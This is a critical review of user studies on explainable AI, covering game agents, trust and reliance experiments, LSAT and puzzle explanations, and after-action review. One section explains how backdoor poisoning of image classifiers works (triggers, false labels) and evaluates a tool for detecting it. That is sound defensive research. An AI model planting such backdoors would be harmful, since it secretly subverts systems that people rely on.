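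The model was more than 99 percent accurate on recorded data that the team had held back from training. Its explanations could still have been false, because the recordings may contain nothing similar to the imagined situation in a counterfactual. The same team's Amidar agent behaved sensibly in familiar positions but unpredictably when the researchers changed one detail. A model fitted only to the agent's normal play could therefore have produced false counterfactuals.

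For the user study, Druce and colleagues planted faults in the AI, so they had a definite record of what users should have learned. Research on mental models usually lacks one. If a player believed the agent was reliable in a situation where the team had made it fail, the team knew she was wrong without having to interpret the agent's behavior.

Players formed false beliefs about the agent. The company calls such beliefs "folk theories" and warns that they can have dangerous results. After the explanations, players understood the agent better and found ways to work around its faults, though some of the false beliefs persisted. A player can benefit from knowing an agent's weaknesses without repairing it, because she can take over the marines whenever it is likely to fail. Similarly, an operator in the field usually can't retrain a system but may be able to decide when to use it.

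According to Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, an article on the company's website, players with explanations also scored higher in the game. If so, this is the program's best example of explanations improving users' understanding and, in turn, their performance. But the article gives no figures. Druce and colleagues give no sample size or effect sizes either, and write that "full study findings are presented elsewhere." The follow-up paper, Moody, Druce and Niehaus's *Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), lists the system's design, its interface and some example explanations as its contributions, but no user study.

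People improve at StarCraft II with practice, and they also learn an agent's habits by playing with it. Without the scores of comparable players who got the same practice but no explanations, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations. They also can't tell whether the gain was large enough to matter, or whether it was limited to players who were already good at the game.

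In a later experiment outside the program, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) gave text or audio explanations to experienced gamers playing alongside a reinforcement learning agent, and found no statistically significant improvement in performance. These explanations arrived during play, when players have little attention to spare, while CAMEL's came afterward. This could explain why the results differed, but the agents and tasks were different too. Fernandes and Sardinha also saw preliminary signs that the value of explanations may depend on the player's expertise.

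### Finding tampered classifiers

Carnegie Mellon's study reported much larger differences between groups than the other studies did. Its users had to find a hidden fault in an AI, so understanding the system better led almost directly to a better score.

The fault was a backdoor. An attacker who can alter a classifier's training data can add a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the pictures and give those pictures the same false label. The classifier then works normally on ordinary pictures but gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. For example, it might identify pandas correctly but label any panda with a certain colored square on it as an airplane. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor because the test pictures don't contain the trigger.

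*Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) presents an interactive tool for finding such backdoors. The tool changes a picture until the classifier gives a different answer. With an ordinary neural network, the necessary changes usually look like faint random noise, so the tool first makes a more stable version of the classifier. This version adds random noise to many copies of the picture, cleans them up with a second network, and takes the most common answer. The changes that fool it are large and visible. If the classifier has a backdoor, they often include patches of color that resemble the trigger.

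The user looks for a suspicious patch, cuts it out or copies its color, and pastes it onto other pictures. If the classifier then assigns most of them the same wrong label, she has good evidence of a backdoor.

Fifteen people with a computer science background and basic knowledge of machine learning tried to sort 50 classifiers into clean and tampered ones. They had first seen ten examples with the correct answers.

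| Group (five people each) | Classifiers sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Tool with the stable version | 89% |
| Tool without the stable version | 68% |
| Saliency maps | 52% |

The saliency maps were a weak baseline for a new tool because they were made from clean pictures, which contain no trigger to highlight. The score of 52 percent is about what people would get by guessing if half of the classifiers had backdoors. This is a useful warning to anyone who expects saliency maps to reveal tampering.

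The comparison between the other two groups is more informative because both could build and test patches. The 21-point difference between them therefore probably reflects the clearer pictures from the stable version. The patches' success rates on tampered classifiers support this, since the first group's patches caused the wrong answer 97 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for the second group's. On clean classifiers, neither group's patches worked more than 6 percent of the time, so a user who built a good patch could usually trust the result.

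With five people per group, one or two unusually careful participants could change an average considerably. A study this small can still be convincing if the groups' scores don't overlap, since all five people in one group would outscore all five in another by chance 1 time in 252. But Sun and colleagues report only the averages, so readers can't check for overlap.

The test was also easy, because the classifiers came from the first and simplest round of TrojAI, a public collection for testing backdoor detection. When the researchers built patches themselves, their success rate fell from 98.8 percent in that round to 82.2 percent in the most complex of the four rounds they tried. These figures exclude backdoors that work through a filter over the whole picture, which the tool can't directly handle because there is no patch to find.

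Turek said in 2021 that a person with the tool had outperformed the automated systems available in September 2020. The user study doesn't test this, since none of its three groups was an automated detector.

The tool suggests a hypothesis and lets the user test it on the classifier, whereas most of the program's explanations give reasons for decisions. On the psychology team's Explanation Scorecard, this would count as exploration, at Level 6 of 7, while a heat map is at Level 1. The result is some evidence that explanations at higher levels are more useful, at least to people inspecting a system before anyone uses it.

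### Better models without better users

Turek's presentation also stated that explainable AI "can improve ML performance," which refers to the model's own accuracy, not to users' performance. The evidence was guided zoom, the Berkeley technique that raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on pictures of birds and by 1.4 on dogs and aircraft. It removed about 15 percent of the classifier's errors on birds and 11 percent on dogs and aircraft.

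No user took part in that comparison. The system uses the explanation method internally to check for errors, and accuracy would rise by the same amount if nobody saw an explanation. According to Turek, guided zoom is especially effective for classes that look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft.

An analyst who accepts every label from the aircraft classifier would gain the full 1.4 points, but an aircraft expert who already catches the errors that guided zoom corrects would at most save some time.

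## Did explanations lead users to trust the AI when it deserved it?

In 2021, Turek presented lessons from the user studies, including that users prefer AI systems that explain their decisions over systems that only give decisions. Turek gave no figures, and not every study found this preference. In Kitware's image search, for example, users were about evenly divided between preferring to work with saliency maps and without them.

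Even a strong preference for explanations would be poor evidence that users trust the AI appropriately, accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. An analyst may like explanations that don't help her tell right answers from wrong ones, because they make her work more interesting or because she can show them to her commander if something goes wrong.

Reported trust has a similar weakness. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites several in which people took an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, regardless of what the explanation contained. An explanation could therefore raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one.

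People may also fail to notice changes in their own trust. In Rosenthal and Carter's *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (2020), explanations at first affected how much participants trusted a robot, judging by their behavior, but the effect faded over repeated trials. The participants' survey answers did not reflect these changes. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a trust questionnaire with a behavioral measure, such as reliance. The combination is better than a questionnaire alone, but researchers still have to check whether users relied on the system when it was right.

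### Explanations for the wrong question

The program funded one study that came close to doing this. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) tested a system that answers yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether the person cut the orange on the plate. To explain an answer, the system highlights the relevant segments of the video and lists the actions, objects and places it detected there.

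The researchers recruited 160 Mechanical Turk workers and divided them into four equal groups. One group answered the questions without any AI, another saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers with their explanations. The fourth saw the same answers with explanations the system had produced for other questions. Everyone answered 20 questions and learned the correct answer after each one. The researchers picked the questions so that the AI was right on 16.

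The table compares the two groups that saw explanations with the group that saw only the AI's answers.

| | Errors | Time per question | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real explanations | Fewer (p < 0.05) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.01) |
| Mismatched explanations | More (p < 0.001) | Shorter (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.05) |

People with mismatched explanations made more errors than people with no AI (p < 0.05), although the AI was right 80 percent of the time. The AI's answers without explanations gave no significant benefit over working alone.

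Agreement with the AI measures reliance. Because the questions had only two possible answers, the error rate measures correct reliance.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that the real explanations helped users identify the AI's mistakes. Their two averages don't establish this. Suppose the AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Correct decisions |
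|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 70 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| With explanations, possibility A | 79 | 9 | 88 | 90 |
| With explanations, possibility B | 77 | 13 | 90 | 84 |

Agreement and correct decisions rise in both possibilities, as they did in the study. But in possibility B, users catch fewer of the AI's mistakes than without explanations.

The totals do show whether users accepted more of the AI's right answers. If users accept *a* right answers and *w* of the 20 wrong ones, they accept *a* + *w* answers in total and make *a* + (20 − *w*) correct decisions. These add up to 2*a* + 20, which doesn't depend on *w*. Both totals rose with real explanations, so users must have accepted more right answers. Both fell with mismatched explanations, so users must have accepted fewer. The researchers had the data to report right and wrong answers separately, which would have shown whether the explanations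 also helped users catch mistakes.

Nourani and colleagues attribute the harm from mismatched explanations to distrust. In their account, users saw explanations that made no sense and quickly rejected the answers. They also say users may have become discouraged and rushed. Careless guessing would push both agreement and accuracy toward 50 percent, so it fits the results as well as distrust does.

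The highlighted segments may also have misdirected people. A user who jumps to the wrong part of the video won't see anyone cutting an orange, and may answer "no" without forming any opinion of the AI. Real highlights would instead take her straight to the scene where she could check the answer herself.

The study's other measures fit this account. After the main task, the three groups that had worked with the AI predicted its answers to 20 new questions about equally well without seeing any explanations. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy also did not differ significantly. The explanations therefore changed how well people used the AI's answers without detectably changing their overall understanding of it. Asking users only how accurate the AI was would not have revealed the harm.

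### First impressions

The program also funded *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), a study of whether explanations protect users from misleading first impressions. Students used a similar video system to check whether kitchen staff followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students searched 30 videos for actions and objects, and the system sorted the videos into matches and non-matches.

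The system recognized some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. Four rules depended on its strengths and four on its weaknesses. The researchers analyzed the results of 110 students. About half began with the rules that depended on strengths, and half with the rules that depended on weaknesses. About half of each group saw explanations.

Students who saw the system's weaknesses first made significantly fewer errors (p < 0.05), though order accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation. They also underestimated how well the system detected the things it was good at. Explanations did not significantly affect the number of errors, and the study found no evidence that they reduced the effect of order.

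Nourani and colleagues think the students who saw the system's strengths first came to rely on it too much. Their evidence is that these students made more errors and, if they had explanations, reported using them more. But a careful user might study the explanations because she doubts the system's answers. If these students were trusting the system instead of checking the videos, one might also expect them to work faster and run fewer searches, but neither difference was significant.

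Tiredness could also explain the result, because students who began with the system's strengths reached the harder rules at the end of the session, while the others did them at the start. The researchers could have tested for over-reliance more directly by recording whether students accepted the system's wrong matches.

The clearer finding is that explanations made students more confident in their predictions about the system, but no more accurate. After the task, each student predicted whether the system would match 12 pictures to a search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9 percent of the time and those who hadn't were right 60.1 percent of the time, but the first group was significantly more confident (p < 0.05). An average of 60 percent across more than 50 people per group is clearly better than chance, though Nourani and colleagues call the predictions similar to guessing.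 An operator who gained confidence this way might stop checking a system she understands no better than before.

### A fake-news detector that users underestimated

Researchers from Texas A&M and the University of Florida tested a fake-news detector with Mechanical Turk workers. Texas A&M led one of the program's performer teams, but the paper has no funding statement, so it isn't certain that the study was part of the program.

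In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked each worker to read a series of news stories, half of them fake, and share 12 true ones. Workers could also report stories as fake or skip them. In most groups, they could click to see the AI detector's verdict. The researchers arranged the stories so that the detector was wrong on one in four, and never told the workers which stories were true.

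One group had no AI, and another saw the detector's verdicts and its confidence in them. Three more groups also saw explanations: heat maps of important keywords, charts of the influence of related articles and sources, or both. The analysis covers 201 people. At the end, participants who had the detector estimated its accuracy.

| What users saw | Estimated accuracy (actual: 75%) | Agreement with the detector |
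|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 53% | About 70% |
| Verdicts and article charts | 59% | About 70% |
| Verdicts and keyword maps | 46% | 51% |
| Verdicts and both explanations | 50% | About 70% |

The keyword-map group agreed with the detector significantly less than every other group did (p < 0.001). Mohseni and colleagues argue that the maps helped these users avoid overtrusting it. About 64 percent of the group mentioned keywords when describing how the detector worked, compared with 18 percent of people who saw only verdicts. The keyword-map users reasonably doubted that the detector could judge the news because they had learned that it relied on keywords.

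However, the maps had no overtrust to prevent, at least on average, because every group thought the detector was much less accurate than it was. The keyword-map group's average estimate was the furthest from the truth. These users may have had good reason for doubt, but their trust was less appropriate than the other groups'.

The low agreement rate may partly reflect how the researchers calculated it. They seem to have counted agreement only when a user had opened the detector's verdict, and the keyword-map group opened verdicts less often than the group with both explanations. Some users in the keyword-map group may have ignored the detector rather than disagreed with it.

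The study also measured whether the stories people shared were true, which is an indirect measure of correct reliance. In the group with both explanations, 75 percent of shared stories were true, compared with 68 percent in the group with no AI (p = 0.050). The explanations did not significantly improve on the verdicts alone. Even the group with both explanations did no better than a user who shared every story the detector called true, which would also have given 75 percent.

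The paper doesn't report how many of the stories the keyword-map group shared were true. That group supposedly benefited from trusting the AI less, so the central claim lacks the measurement that could support it. The 2020 abstract described users as adjusting their trust "accordingly for model limitations." The abstract of the published version (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2021) is more careful and refers to users' "perceptions of model limitations," which can be wrong.

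### UCLA's bottle-opening robot

UCLA's performer team studied trust in a robot that opens medicine bottles, some of which have safety caps. The program's toolkit, XAITK, includes this work under the entry *Explaining Robot Behaviour*. That links the work to the program, although the entry lists no funder.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, built the robot's control system from two components. A planner had learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, usually open a bottle. A touch model predicted the best next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. Both learned from 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a glove that measured hand position and force.

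The researchers first tested how much each component contributed to the robot's success. The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times. It succeeded significantly more often with both components than with either one alone, and its success rates with each component alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.72).

In the user study, 150 students in five groups watched one video of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing. One group saw only the videos. Each of the other groups also saw a live display of the planner's steps, a live display of the gripper forces, both displays, or a text summary at the end. Students then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without explanations and predicted each next action from eight options. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds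 et al., 2019) reports the averages.

| Explanation | Trust rating | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Gripper forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Planned steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Planned steps and gripper forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Both groups that saw the planned steps trusted the robot significantly more than the group with no explanation did (p = 0.027 for the steps alone and p = 0.019 for both displays). They also made better predictions (p = 0.004 and p = 0.002). The evidence is stronger for the predictions, because the differences in trust would not remain significant after a standard correction for the ten possible comparisons among the five groups.

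Edmonds and colleagues treat higher trust as the better result, but every group watched the same robot in the same videos, so an 11-point difference in trust can't reflect a difference in reliability. To find out which group's trust was more appropriate, the researchers would have had to compare the ratings with how often the robot opened that bottle. The study also didn't measure reliance, because students didn't have to decide whether to use the robot.

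The paper uses prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a robot more if they can predict it. But someone who correctly predicts that a robot will fail has no reason to trust it with the job. Prediction accuracy is a better measure of the students' mental models, and by that measure the result is impressive because students made better predictions even after the explanations were gone, which participants in the 4-Towers experiment generally did not do.

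This may be because students mainly learned which movement counted as a "push" or a "twist," and in what order the movements usually came. That would help with the same bottle but might not help anyone predict when the robot would fail on a new one. Predictions improved significantly with the planner's display and the text summary, which both named the robot's actions, but not with the force display, which didn't name them.

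Edmonds and colleagues also conclude that the components that contribute most to performance don't necessarily produce the explanations that raise trust most, but their evidence is thin. Although the touch model did better on the bottle with the most complicated cap, the components were about equally successful over all five bottles. Trust ratings for the planned steps and the gripper forces didn't differ significantly either.

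Two components can be about equally useful to a robot even if only one produces an explanation that clearly raises users' trust above the baseline. A buyer who judges how well a component works by how much users trust its explanation could therefore choose badly.

### Advice to a self-driving car

UC Berkeley's team let users influence the AI as well as receive explanations from it. Turek calls such systems "advisable" and describes them as the counterpart of explainable ones, because they take in explanations from people and change their behavior. In a hypothetical example, a user might give a self-driving car a written rule to slow down when a ball rolls into the street. Such a rule can supply knowledge that the car's training missed.

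According to Turek, this kind of advice improved the car's safety and users' trust, and the ability to give advice raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did. Turek cited two papers by Kim and colleagues, from 2018 and 2020, but gave no sample size or effect size and didn't say how the researchers measured trust.

If the advice made the car safer, users had good reason to trust it more, unlike in the UCLA study, where trust rose although the robot stayed the same. Trust in the car could still have risen more than the improvement in safety justified, and some of the increase may have come from a feeling of control. Mohseni and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kocielnik and colleagues in which users who felt more in control of an AI trusted it more. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some users a car that accepts their advice but doesn't act on it. If those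 users' trust rose just as much, the ability to give advice would be making them trust a car that was no safer.

### Trust in game-playing agents

Charles River Analytics says on its web page *Explainable AI* that user studies demonstrated increased trust in its AI and better collaboration with it. The page doesn't describe the studies' design or give any numbers. It lists a paper by Druce, Harradon and Tittle on trust in reinforcement learning agents, and the paper's title gives the aim as "Increasing User Trust."

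Increasing users' trust makes sense when people refuse to use a reliable agent. But a good explanation of the company's brittle Amidar agent should have lowered most users' trust in it, and players in the company's StarCraft II study needed some distrust to work around the faults planted in the agent. A report of increased trust therefore means little without figures on how reliable the agent was and when users relied on it.

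### How many studies tested appropriate trust

The table shows what each study measured and how firmly it belongs to the program.

| Study | Link to the program | Stated trust | Reliance | Correct reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions | Program funding | Estimated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Errors on yes-or-no questions |
| First impressions | Program funding | Estimated accuracy | Reported use of explanations | Inferred from task errors |
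| Fake news | Performer's university, no funder named | Estimated accuracy | Agreement with the AI | Truth of shared stories, but not for every group |
| UCLA robot | Program's toolkit | Trust rating | Not measured | Not measured |
| Berkeley driving | Program manager's slides | Increase reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Charles River agents | Performer team | Increase reported | Not reported | Not reported |

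Only the video-question study clearly tested appropriate trust. It compared how much users relied on the AI, and how correct their decisions were, across explanation conditions. The fake-news study partly tested it. None of the six studies separately reported how often users accepted the AI's right answers and how often they accepted its wrong ones.

SRI's visual question answering study separated the AI's right and wrong answers, but users only predicted whether the AI would be correct and did not have to decide whether to act on its answer.

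## When do explanations help, and when do they do harm?

Four of the lessons Turek listed in July 2021 concern when explanations work. The task must be hard enough for an explanation to make a difference. Explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are especially valuable in edge cases, the unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation can hurt the user's performance. Measures can also change over time.

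Turek gave no figures for these lessons and didn't link them to particular experiments. The teams' published studies and later research support some lessons better than others.

### Is a hard task enough?

The lesson that a task must be "difficult enough that the AI explanation helps" is partly true by definition, but it leads to the reasonable prediction that people who already do a task well won't gain much from explanations. Kitware's image search results fit this prediction, since nearly all the benefit of the saliency maps came from small objects in cluttered scenes. However, the evidence for any benefit was weak.

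But explanations don't always help with hard tasks. Choosing between COGLE's drones was hard, and explanations barely improved users' choices. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp contrast between two hard tasks.

In one task, people had to work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The researchers divided 100 people into five equal groups and picked puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The group without the AI's help solved 24.6 percent. Another group saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw either a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option. These four groups solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, with no significant differences among them.

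The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on 60 percent of them. This time, explanations written by a language model (an AI that generates text) made a large difference.

| What users saw besides the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Users' accuracy |
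|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The group with the language model's explanations did significantly better than every other group, and only this group beat the AI's own 60 percent. With only 20 people per group, the true gain could be much smaller than 24 points. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting wrong answers, so at least one is probably a copying error.

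The contrast may arise because readers can check a written argument step by step against the wording of a logic question. A sentence about a visual pattern is harder to check because readers have to translate it back into shapes. This would also fit the program's study of cooking videos, where explanations directed users to the scene that could settle the question. But ease of checking can't fully explain the contrast, because LSAT users could also check the human experts' explanations, which helped much less.

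### When the AI is wrong

An explanation can improve a decision by leading the user to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Turek's lesson implies that explanations help mainly when the AI is wrong. SRI's visual question answering study supports this most directly, because explanations significantly improved users' predictions only when the AI was wrong. The cooking-video study, by contrast, showed only that explanations led users to accept more right answers.

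The LSAT figures make it possible to compare the two effects. Suppose the AI answers a share *p* of the questions correctly. If the user accepts a share *A* of its right answers and corrects a share *C* of its wrong ones, then

Accuracy = *p* × *A* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

The AI was right 60 percent of the time. When it was right, users scored 62.5 percent if they saw only its answer and 89.2 percent with the language model's explanations. When it was wrong, they scored 27.5 percent and 47.5 percent. Overall, users scored 48.5 percent without explanations and 72.5 percent with them. Of this 24-point gain, 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. The difference is partly because right answers were more common, but users' scores also improved more when the AI was right (by 26.7 points) than when it was wrong (by 20 points).

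In the shape puzzles, explanations may have made it harder for people to correct the AI's mistakes. People with written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group that saw the AI's answer. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5 percent. The differences among the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

In a larger experiment, people relied more on the AI but did not make better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the US Army Research Laboratory and two universities, tested 320 people. Each person used a short table of facts to judge either whether students would pass a class or whether people earned more than a certain income. Some saw only a language model's prediction, while others also saw an explanation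 in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned the correct answer after each.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). But people shown neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its predictions (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations raised reliance on the AI's wrong predictions at least as much as on its right ones.

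This doesn't rule out a small gain in accuracy. The decisions had only two options, and the AI was right about 70 percent of the time. Suppose explanations made users accept an additional 5 percent of both the right and the wrong predictions. In 100 decisions, they would gain 3.5 correct answers and lose 1.5, and a study of this size could easily miss a net gain of two. But users would be no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The gain would come from following the AI more often, which they might also do if someone told them to.

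The claim that explanations matter most in edge cases is harder to check. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021), a review by the program's psychology team, describes a study by Alam of a simulated medical diagnosis system. Explanations affected users' trust and satisfaction only at critical moments, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. This supports the claim, but effects on trust and satisfaction don't show that users made better decisions.

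Whether an explanation helps or harms seems to depend heavily on whether it reveals the AI's mistake. A heat map can show that the system looked at the wrong object, and SRI's related questions could expose contradictory answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a paper on AI advice about tutoring, notes that people are more likely to question an AI's decision when its visual and written explanations conflict. An explanation of a wrong answer gives the user no such clue if it is as coherent as an explanation of a right one.

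### The cost of reading explanations

The program's studies somewhat support the lesson about mental effort. In both the 4-Towers experiment and SRI's visual question answering study, people who saw the most explanations did not make better predictions overall than people who saw fewer.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared long explanations with short ones and with none. His software explains agents that act on explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. A full explanation lists everything that led to an action, while a contrastive explanation covers only why the agent did one thing instead of another. For example, an agent picks up its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. The contrastive explanation of why the agent didn't borrow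 someone else's card has two parts: its own card is available, and it prefers to use its own.

Winikoff analyzed responses from 104 people who read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none, and said after each scenario whether they believed the system had done what it should. In two of the six scenarios, people given full explanations were significantly less convinced of this than people given none (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six scenarios.

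The result also concerns participants' beliefs rather than the quality of their decisions, since nobody had to choose whether to let the drone continue. A drop in confidence is harmful only if the system deserved confidence, as Winikoff believes these systems did. Average trust was lower with full explanations than with none, but not significantly. Contrastive explanations produced significantly higher trust than full ones, with median ratings out of 5 of 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone.

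Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complicated, though he didn't measure mental effort. An explanation also gives people more to disagree with. Participants preferred full explanations to contrastive ones in only two scenarios, the same two in which full explanations lowered confidence. A developer who only asked users which kind they wanted would have missed the drop in confidence.

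Explanations can slow decisions for reasons other than length. Marusich and colleagues' neutral and persuasive explanations were similar in length, and the researchers started timing only once the whole text was on the screen. People still took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive version. They may have been trying to work out how much of it to believe.

### How results change over time

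Turek's lesson that measures change over time leaves open which ones change and in which direction. Some effects fade, as in Rosenthal and Carter's robot study, where explanations affected trust at first but not after repeated trials. Others may take time to appear. In another of Alam's findings, reported by Mueller and colleagues, explanations of single decisions raised satisfaction right away, while explanations of how the system works in general affected users' final judgments of how well they understood it. A short study would therefore tend to favor explanations of single decisions.

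Explanations can also change how fast people learn, but this effect is easy to misread. In Fernandes and Sardinha's experiment with gamers, the 14 players without explanations averaged 125 points and the 24 with them averaged 114, which was not a statistically significant difference. Players with audio explanations improved 2.4 times as fast as players with none, but all groups reached about the same peak.

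Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent. But if players with explanations had the same peak and a lower average, they probably started lower and so had more room to improve. The explanations may have distracted them at first, and their steeper improvement may just show them getting used to the distraction. Researchers would have to compare how soon each group reached a given score to tell faster learning from a slower start.

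### After-action review for AI

Oregon State University's team came to think that explanations alone leave users with too much work. According to Dodge and colleagues, participants in the team's earlier studies had to build a mental model of the agent and also invent a method for building one. The team therefore gave users a method, its after-action review for AI.

The US Army devised the original after-action review in the mid-1970s as a group discussion of what happened in an exercise and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur that found benefits from such reviews of human performance. The version for AI needs a facilitator, who runs the session, and one or more assessors, who know the subject but needn't know AI. It has seven steps:

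1. The facilitator defines the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator reviews what was supposed to happen at a particular decision.
4. An assessor identifies what actually happened.
5. An assessor describes why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what the decision has taught them about the agent.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws general lessons from all of them.

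Steps 3 to 6 repeat for every decision under review. The team allows some flexibility within each step. In its early studies, for example, it asked assessors at step 3 what they thought should happen in the next three rounds of the game.

Khanna and colleagues tested the procedure on 65 people with at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and no training in AI. They assigned 33 to the procedure and 32 to a comparison group by coin flip. Everyone watched the team's model-based agent lose a game of Tug of War and could explore the same explanation, a search tree that included the agent's estimated chances of winning.

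Their job was to find flaws in the agent's reasoning at two decisions. The researchers had identified ten, five at each decision. Half were impossible predictions about the game, such as two new soldiers from a building that can produce only one per round. The other half were faulty estimates of who would win. In one, the agent put its chance of winning at 0.1 percent after buying two marines but above 99 percent after buying one.

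Both groups first predicted the agent's move, then watched it and described what the agent had done. Only the review group had to explain why the agent had made the move and what they would change. When these participants reported a problem in the tree, they answered similar questions about it and could label it. They also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the comparison group could move around freely.

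| Average per participant | With the procedure | Without it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall (share of the ten flaws found) | 23.3% | 8.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Precision (flaws found as a share of reports) | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.046 |

People often raise recall at the expense of precision, because someone who reports everything will catch every flaw but also give many false alarms. The review group improved on both, so it wasn't just reporting more problems. It also did better on each of the ten flaws.

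Khanna and colleagues describe the review group as almost six times as likely to find any given flaw. That figure is an average odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Measured by recall, the review group found about three times as many flaws, 2.3 out of ten compared with 0.8. This is still a large improvement, and it did not require changing the explanation.

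Even with the procedure, however, people missed more than three-quarters of the flaws, although they knew the agent would lose and the researchers had exaggerated some flaws that pilot participants rarely noticed. The two-hour session was probably too short. Precision was also low, but the score understates how accurate participants were, because they got no extra credit for reporting the same flaw twice and could report anything they considered a problem, including bad strategy.

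The experiment also can't show which part of the procedure worked. Both groups received the introduction and made predictions, so the difference must come from the extra questions, the labels, the row-by-row search or the added time. The review group spent significantly longer on both decisions. Participants who used labels about AI, arithmetic or the game tended to find more flaws (correlations of 0.46 to 0.54), but better participants may have written better labels.

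The two groups' ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly, even though one group spent more time and did more writing. This complicates the lesson that effort hinders performance. Khanna and colleagues draw on cognitive load theory, which separates the effort of dealing with a confusing presentation from the effort of learning. A good procedure should reduce the first kind and increase the second. Struggling with 24 reward bars and writing down why a forecast is impossible are both hard work, but the writing is more likely to teach a user something about the agent.

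In later work, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, extended the procedure to agents in more complex environments.

### Explanation as teaching

The Oregon State team concluded that learning from an AI's explanations is much like other kinds of learning. Dodge and colleagues argue that developers should treat an explanation as part of teaching someone to do a particular task with the AI. Teachers set a goal before they choose a lesson or a test, and developers could do the same. If users need to know when an agent fails, the lesson should include failures and the test should cover new ones. No explanation was best for all 14 decisions in the 4-Towers game, which is unsurprising because a teacher wouldn't expect one presentation to suit every student and topic.

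The program's psychology team reached a similar view from older research. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which students learned more when they explained material to themselves or to someone else. They recommend letting users try a system, watch it succeed and fail, and find the limits beyond which it stops working well. Clancey and Hoffman's *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws lessons from intelligent tutoring systems, which teach a subject and adapt to the student. Their developers had long faced many of the same problems.

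This view explains some of the program's results well. A heat map gives users an observation, but they must work out what it implies about the system. After-action review makes users state a conclusion, which may be why it helped. Carnegie Mellon's tool for finding tampered classifiers also required users to make a guess and test it.

Teaching users about a system takes time, and two hours is a long lesson for two moves in a game. Teaching also helps only if the system has regularities to learn and stays the same. The Amidar agent had memorized its moves, so no teacher could have given users a general rule for them. If developers update a system every few weeks, its users may have to learn its weaknesses again.

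### Before or after the user decides

The timing of explanations probably accounts for much of the difference between these studies' results. In SRI's visual question answering study, users saw explanations before making their predictions, and the explanations improved those predictions. In the 4-Towers and COGLE studies, users saw explanations afterward, and these had little effect on their predictions for the next case.

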